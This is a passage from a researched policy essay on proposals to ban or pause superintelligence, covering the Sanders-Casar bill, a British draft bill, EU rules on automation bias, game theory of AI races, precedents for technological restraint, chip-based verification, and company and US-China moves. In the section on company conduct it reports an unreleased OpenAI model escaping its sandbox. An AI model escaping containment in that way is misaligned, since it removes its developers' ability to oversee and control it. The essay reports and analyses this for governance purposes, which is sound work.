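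The research trait is more debatable. OpenAI's agents completed less than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, and METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. If "automate" means doing the whole job, no public model clearly qualifies. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. A court could reasonably find that this help "greatly accelerates" research.

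Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs. According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may expect companies to repair existing models instead of destroying them. A developer could perhaps train a model to refuse to help with weapons. Removing its ability to speed up AI research would be much harder, because that relies on the same programming skill as building websites.

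Narrow systems could have a precursor trait too. A program that designs drug molecules might also be able to design a nerve agent, and a poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. A ban based on single traits applies whether or not a system is general, though the sponsors presumably don't want to imprison poker researchers. The verbs are also broad. A hospital that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would "possess" it, and an investor might "fund" one.

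Penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Many laws punish recklessness where the danger is great, so this is less alarming than it sounds, but it becomes a problem if a careful developer can't tell from the law which systems it forbids.

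### Permanent or conditional?

Gary Marcus objected to the bill on September 3, the day Sanders and Casar announced it, and preferred conditional wording by Aguirre. Axios noted that day that the sponsors had not released the full text, so Marcus was not responding to the definition they introduced three weeks later.

The legal difference between a conditional and a permanent ban is smaller than it seems. Congress could repeal a permanent ban at any time, and the officials running a conditional one could keep finding that nobody had met the conditions. But under a conditional ban, developers know what evidence would change the rule, and people who want to wait can support it alongside people who want a permanent ban. The Sanders-Casar bill would make the ban permanent, so people who only want to wait would have to support more than they want.

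Somebody also has to judge whether the conditions hold. The Statement on Superintelligence requires "broad scientific consensus" but does not say how many scientists would have to agree. In Grace's survey of AI researchers, at least 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, so the field was far from a consensus on safety in 2023. The Statement also falls well short of Aguirre's standard that definitions of prohibited development be as crisp as possible.

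Other critics object to the ban itself. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called it a profound mistake because more capable AI could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families. That objection applies much more to the pause and the precursor ban than to a ban limited to superintelligence, because the first two would restrict the models scientists use now. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Some AI company employees, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety systems team, endorsed the bill.

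The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has little chance of becoming law in its present form. Fortune considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes international control of AI. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. In an interview released on November 11, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" in the new Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, and thought it might win some Republican votes. According to Reason, the present bill uses that term once and never defines it, so the drafters of a skinny bill would have to start by defining it.

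### The British bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition depends on the system's power, not on how it compares with people. A general AI that did office work as well as people would not meet it unless it could also defeat the state, and any system that could do that would meet it even if it obeyed its owner perfectly.

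Most of the draft concerns what might come before superintelligence. Suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of who uses it and report suspicious customers. Developers would have to take precautions against improving four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people into causing harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. For instance, they would have to filter training data and avoid rewarding those skills in training.

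The draft treats automated AI research more harshly. Anyone who deliberately pursued AI systems that carry out much of AI research without a person approving each important stage could go to prison for life, the same maximum as for building a superintelligence. Companies could face fines of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. Good intentions or compliance with a voluntary safety code would be no defence. The offences apply only where a substantial part of the work happens in the United Kingdom, but they could reach Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

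The draft's definition of the money skill covers the ability to obtain or direct financial assets independently, on a scale sufficient to buy infrastructure or services. A share-trading program, one of the oldest kinds of narrow agent, can already do that. The draft also counts work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence, which carries a possible life sentence. Read literally, this would cover programmers at a bank who improve a trading program. A court could avoid this result, because a precursor skill must be one where greater proficiency reasonably indicates that superintelligence is near, but the draft should state that limit more plainly.

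Sobel introduced the bill on September 8. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 next year to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A minister had told the House of Lords in July that the government's general policy is to rely on the AI Security Institute for knowledge of what models can do and to bring in a "regulation for growth" bill (Hansard, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

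Parliament set the bill's second reading for November 13. Sobel introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, according to Stan. That procedure gives backbenchers a few minutes to argue for a law but doesn't secure time to pass it. Private members' bills very rarely become law, and this one has little chance without the government's support.

### Which fears the proposals would answer

MIRI's proposed treaty closely fits the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the institute. It would stop the training of more capable models before anyone has to know whether people can control them. It would also let development resume once that is safe.

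Aguirre's caps on computing fit his argument less well. He thinks the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, but a system that only answers questions can take as much computing to train as an agent. The caps would stop both, so he needs separate rules to favour tools below the limit.

Sparrow feared a machine that nobody could overrule, even a friendly one. ControlAI's definition would cover that machine. The conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence might still allow it, because scientists could agree that a superintelligence was controllable while its owner used it to dominate everyone else. Of those conditions, only strong public support would give the people being dominated a say.

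Kulveit and colleagues worry about AI that is just good enough and cheap enough to replace workers. Of the definitions of superintelligence, only the sponsors' original "match or exceed" comes close to covering such AI, and the bill appears to no longer include it. The ban on systems that can automate AI research would probably block such AI too, though that isn't its purpose. Rules about ownership and taxes would better serve someone whose main concern is wages and political power. None of the seven proposals mentions machine suffering, which is the reason for Metzinger's moratorium.

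The critics who think AGI is a bad goal might prefer the Sanders-Casar bill's approval process to its pause. After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the new department before starting work and get approval before releasing a system. If the department required a purpose more specific than "general assistance", developers would have to decide what each system was for, and testers would know what to test.

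Dennett is the hardest to place because he thought nobody should make artificial colleagues, but his remedies regulate how people present and use AI, while these proposals mostly regulate what they may develop. A superintelligence ban would not stop a doctor from trusting a mediocre diagnostic program. Conversely, Dennett's licences and labels would let a company build a superintelligence as long as it described the product honestly and accepted liability for it, but liability would offer little protection if the system killed everyone.

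Dennett might have liked one idea in ControlAI's draft. Under the draft, an AI system acts "independently" when a person's involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or when the person only carries out the system's directions. So a company couldn't make an agent count as a tool by hiring someone to click "approve".

### Legal rules against over-trust

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act explicitly addresses over-trust. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including many that sort job applicants, mark exams or assess whether people can repay loans. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of any tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

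These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

The requirement to be aware of automation bias is probably the weakest part of Article 14, since the Pakistani doctors did worse with flawed advice despite their training. The duty to design for oversight is more promising, because a company could meet it with something like the traffic-light warnings that helped doctors in Qazi's trial. But the article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the trusting reviewer missed almost twice as many errors as the careful one while using the same system. A regulator could detect this difference by planting known errors and counting how many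 the reviewers caught.

Article 14 also leaves out some of the best-known cases of suspected over-trust. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Maven. It also does not class a chatbot as high-risk merely because a lawyer uses it to write a brief. Older rules already cover the lawyer. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a brief promises under Rule 11 to have made a reasonable inquiry into the law, and judges have fined lawyers who signed briefs citing invented cases. This puts the duty on the person who can most easily check. The growth of Charlotin's database suggests that fines haven't yet solved the problem.

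European data protection law goes further in one respect, giving people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means when the effects on them are serious. A company might try to avoid this by having an employee sign off on the software's recommendations. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency that only supplied scores to lenders was itself making an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on the score. Over-trust therefore has a legal consequence, because a person who merely follows the software may not count as having made the decision.

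The EU now has rough counterparts to most of Dennett's remedies, though nobody designed them as a set.

| Dennett's remedy | Nearest EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a system's limits | Instructions for high-risk systems must state their accuracy and known risks | December 2027 for most uses |
| Penalties for false human likeness | Chatbots must tell people they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | August 2026 |
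| Licences for operators | Organisations must give oversight of high-risk systems to people with suitable training and authority | December 2027 for most uses |
| Strict liability | Makers are liable for harm from defective software without proof of negligence | December 9, 2026 |

The rules are furthest from Dennett's proposal on licences. Employers decide whether their staff have enough training, and nobody has to pass a test, as Dennett wanted, by finding a system's gaps. The liability rules are closer to his proposal. A victim must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can consider how the maker presented it. A company that advertised a limited program as an expert might therefore have to pay if someone was harmed because they believed the advertisement.

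The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines on how organisations can deploy AI agents safely. Like Dennett's proposals, the bill concerns the use of AI rather than its development. But the guidelines would be voluntary, according to Common Dreams, so an organisation that already trusts its agents too much would have little reason to adopt them.

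## Whether a refusal to build could hold

The usual objection to a pause or a ban is that someone will build general AI anyway. This may mean that refusing is futile, because another company or country will soon build the same system, or that it is harmful, because whoever builds it instead will be more reckless or tyrannical. Amodei (2026) relies partly on the second claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build general AI first.

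A refusal to build general AI can help even if someone else eventually builds it, because a later arrival leaves more time for safety work. A leader that stops also slows down the companies that learn from it, and Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". But the objection that refusal is futile gets stronger as the number of possible builders grows. If ten developers could build general AI and each independently had a 90% chance of refraining, the chance that all ten refrained would be about 35%. A refusal that relies on everyone's conscience will therefore probably fail. To last, it has to change what builders expect to gain or what they are able to do.

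### Two games

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build general AI. Each scores 3 if both refrain, and 1 if both build, because a race is expensive and dangerous. If only one builds, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. In the table, A's score comes first.

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B refrains, A gets 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. So A does better by building, whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by refraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

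A state that builds general AI alone may also lose control of it. If that risk lowers the lone builder's score from 4 to 2, A does better by refraining (3) than by building (2) when B refrains. Mutual refusal is then stable, because neither state gains by breaking it. But a race is also stable, because a state that refrains while its rival builds still scores 0.

Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on how much each side trusts the other to refrain. If A thinks B will refrain with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from refraining and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from building. Refraining is therefore better for A when *p* is above one half.

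The dispute about racing is therefore partly about which game the states are playing, and that depends on how dangerous they think building is. Suppose a state that builds alone scores 4 if it keeps control and 0 if it doesn't. Its average score falls below 3 once the chance of losing control passes 25%. If the state considers losing control much worse than letting a rival win, and scores it at −8, the threshold drops to about 8%. Katja Grace, who ran the survey of AI researchers, argued similarly in her 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" that people too readily describe AI as an arms race, when the winner might destroy itself along with everyone else.

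Both states have to see the danger, though. If A believes it is in the second game but B believes it is in the first, B will build. A will expect this and build too.

Restraint can also survive in the first game if the states play it repeatedly. A state that cheats gains 1 point once, but loses 2 points in every later round if its rival then builds as well. With these scores, a state does better by keeping the agreement as long as the chance of another round is above one in three. Many ordinary agreements between rivals last for this reason. But repetition doesn't help if the first general AI gives its owner a permanent advantage, because then there are no later rounds.

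### Technologies that people have held back from

The objection often rests on a belief that people always build what they can. Grace's essay lists counterexamples, including some that would have been valuable. For instance, from the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A strep, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in "Paths Untaken" (2022) that technological restraint is more common than people think. Such restraint is easy to overlook because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace.

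Human cloning is a good example of a refusal that appears to have held. Scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, and Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible. Many countries forbid it, and no human clone has been confirmed, even though the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is not binding.

Restraint has a more mixed record with germline editing, which changes DNA that children pass on to their own children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and no other group has announced such a birth. But by 2025, start-ups were raising money for research on editing embryos.

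Grace finds it notable that countries held back from human genetic engineering without any explicit agreement, even though engineering might have made them more competitive. This is encouraging for opponents of general AI, but the temptation was much smaller than it is with AI. An enhanced child takes about twenty years to grow up, whereas a company can start selling a better AI model within weeks of finishing it.

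The 1975 Asilomar conference, which Grace examined in a 2015 case study, resembles AI in a different way, because the researchers themselves raised the alarm. In 1974 a group of biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments and a ban on the most dangerous ones. Regulators relaxed the rules as the fears faded.

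Asilomar is a better precedent for a short pause than for a lasting refusal. The Asilomar scientists also faced an easier task than AI researchers would, because their field was small and depended heavily on public grants, which let funders enforce the rules. The leading AI developers answer to investors, who lose money when work stops.

Nuclear weapons come closest to AI in what rival states have at stake. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. In a 2019 article drawing lessons for military AI from this history, Maas argued that international norms can slow the spread of a weapon and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started.

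But the nuclear powers limited weapons they already had, and none of the main rivals gave them up. A similar outcome for general AI would not satisfy people who think a single system could be fatal. Nuclear weapons also have no civilian customers, so a state that gave up some warheads didn't have to take a useful product away from its hospitals and businesses.

The call not to create mirror-image bacteria is the most recent case, and the closest to what opponents of general AI want. The molecules of life have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would have all of its molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that it might be impossible to stop it spreading. They recommended that nobody create one, although some of them had been working towards it themselves.

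These scientists acted at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed. They also wanted to keep the benefits, and chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules for drugs without making a living cell. Aguirre similarly proposes building tools instead of AGI, hoping to keep the benefits. But mirror bacteria had no industry behind them, so the scientists gave up very little. Companies have already invested heavily in general AI, and many people doubt that tools could provide the same benefits.

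This record shows that people do not always build what they can. It is much weaker evidence that they would hold back from building general AI, because they have held back most completely where there was little money or military power to gain.

### How rivals could check on each other

Trust matters less if each side can see what the other is doing. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining.

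Countries could verify an AI agreement by tracking chips. One Dutch company, ASML, sells all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they leave the few factories that make them, then check that they are where their owners say. The largest data centres are also hard to hide, since they use as much electricity as a city and satellites can photograph them. These bottlenecks make AI somewhat like nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium or plutonium.

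But the checks would have to be very good. Suppose the world has ten million chips like Nvidia's H100 and inspectors account for 99.9% of them. On the assumptions used in the earlier table of computing limits, the other 10,000 could reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold for the Sanders-Casar pause, in about a month, and Aguirre's limit of 10<sup>27</sup> in almost eight years. A higher limit is therefore easier to enforce, but it also permits more dangerous systems.

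Better algorithms would shorten these times every year. Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can train a new model or run an old one for customers. Training and running a model are getting harder to tell apart, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt tasks, which looks much like ordinary use. Counting chips also wouldn't control models that companies have already released for anyone to download.

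American export controls could also eventually make a treaty harder to verify. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which gives China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Outsiders would find those factories harder to monitor. Amodei wants to keep the controls, which help preserve the American lead, while also seeking China's cooperation on safety.

Verification can be imperfect and still useful, as long as it catches cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If a secret project needed a year to gain a decisive lead, inspectors who usually found such projects within three months would remove most of the reason to start one.

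### What the companies have done

Anthropic used to promise that it would unilaterally pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. It reasoned that refusing to build would be harmful if only careful developers stopped, because the least careful would then set the pace.

By late summer the companies were under pressure to slow down. In August, OpenAI paused its frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*), but it still released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later. Altman then told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at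 both OpenAI and Anthropic and left the industry, accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

On September 12, the heads of four leading AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published his essay on pacing in the morning. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed soon afterwards. In the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

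Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman justified the shift towards safety by saying it would have a downside but was worth it to maintain confidence in American companies. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press the two companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. The experts may be right, but a rule that a company wants for selfish reasons can still be a good one. The companies' actions since September are better evidence of how serious they are.

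Anthropic has taken the most significant steps that outsiders can see. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that it will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

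Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic also released two new models in November. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of any delay a company would have needed anyway.

The 14-day wait shows how competition limits what one company will do alone. Amodei wants the law to require a pause of 60 to 90 days at the same point, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. Anthropic has adopted less than a quarter of the wait it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. One would expect this from a company that wants to slow down but fears falling behind, though a company that mainly wanted to look responsible might do the same.

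OpenAI has postponed selling shares to the public, which Altman says is because it has too much safety work to do first, but it has not given up its main goal. In September, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still put building an automated AI researcher first among the company's plans. On November 30, *People must remain in control of the future* called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but also proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people.

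Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) notes in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that these talks began after Hassabis proposed such a body in July, but before September.

Companies could slow down at any time without a law, but Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list competition, profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law. So even companies that sincerely want to slow down have a reason to want the government involved.

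Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices push rivals to match them. The blogger Mowshowitz doubts this strategy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which makes it harder to justify staying at the front on safety grounds alone.

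### Washington and Beijing

The US government prefers to leave safety largely to the companies. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord calling for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump described it as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility. The accord mentions possible future laws but doesn't require anyone to slow down.

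Sacks opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would catch up and regulation would protect the largest companies from smaller competitors, who can less easily afford to comply. In September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". This challenge fits badly with his argument about China, because a voluntary American slowdown would help China as much as a compulsory one. A company's refusal to slow down when its rivals don't also proves little about its motives, since in the first of the two games even a state that would prefer mutual restraint does better by building.

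The United States took the same position abroad. At the UN Security Council on September 23, Amodei and Altman asked governments to set safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global governance. He said the United States wanted its allies to share in the technology's benefits. Britain and France disagreed, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 next year.

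China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming cliques and against powers seeking "digital hegemony", and urged countries to promote open-source models. This position appeals to countries that fear depending on American companies. Promoting open-source models would also make a refusal harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it.

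China's leaders do have some concern about the danger, though. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. It doesn't commit the government to anything, but it is some evidence that influential people in China see themselves in the second game.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, and in September they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions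 made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

None of this limits what either country may build. The reported military agreement is about how much authority to give machines, so it is closer to Dennett's concern than to Aguirre's. The hotline could still matter later, because countries that report accidents to each other learn how dangerous the systems are, and both have to believe in the danger before restraint can be stable.

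### Who should stop first?

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, and that China will pull ahead if they slow down more. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company stopped for six weeks, the US would lose almost a quarter of a six-month lead. A delay at one company would reduce the lead by less, because its American rivals would keep working.

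Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Lifland wants to stop AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to.

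Stopping first could work in the second game by raising China's confidence that the United States will refrain, but in the first game it would give China the lead. Nobody knows which game Chinese leaders believe they are playing. A short pause would be a way to find out without giving up the whole American lead, since three months would leave half of a six-month lead intact. But China could easily keep building during those three months, so the offer would be more persuasive if American developers let Chinese inspectors confirm the pause and promised to extend it for as long as China also paused and allowed inspections.
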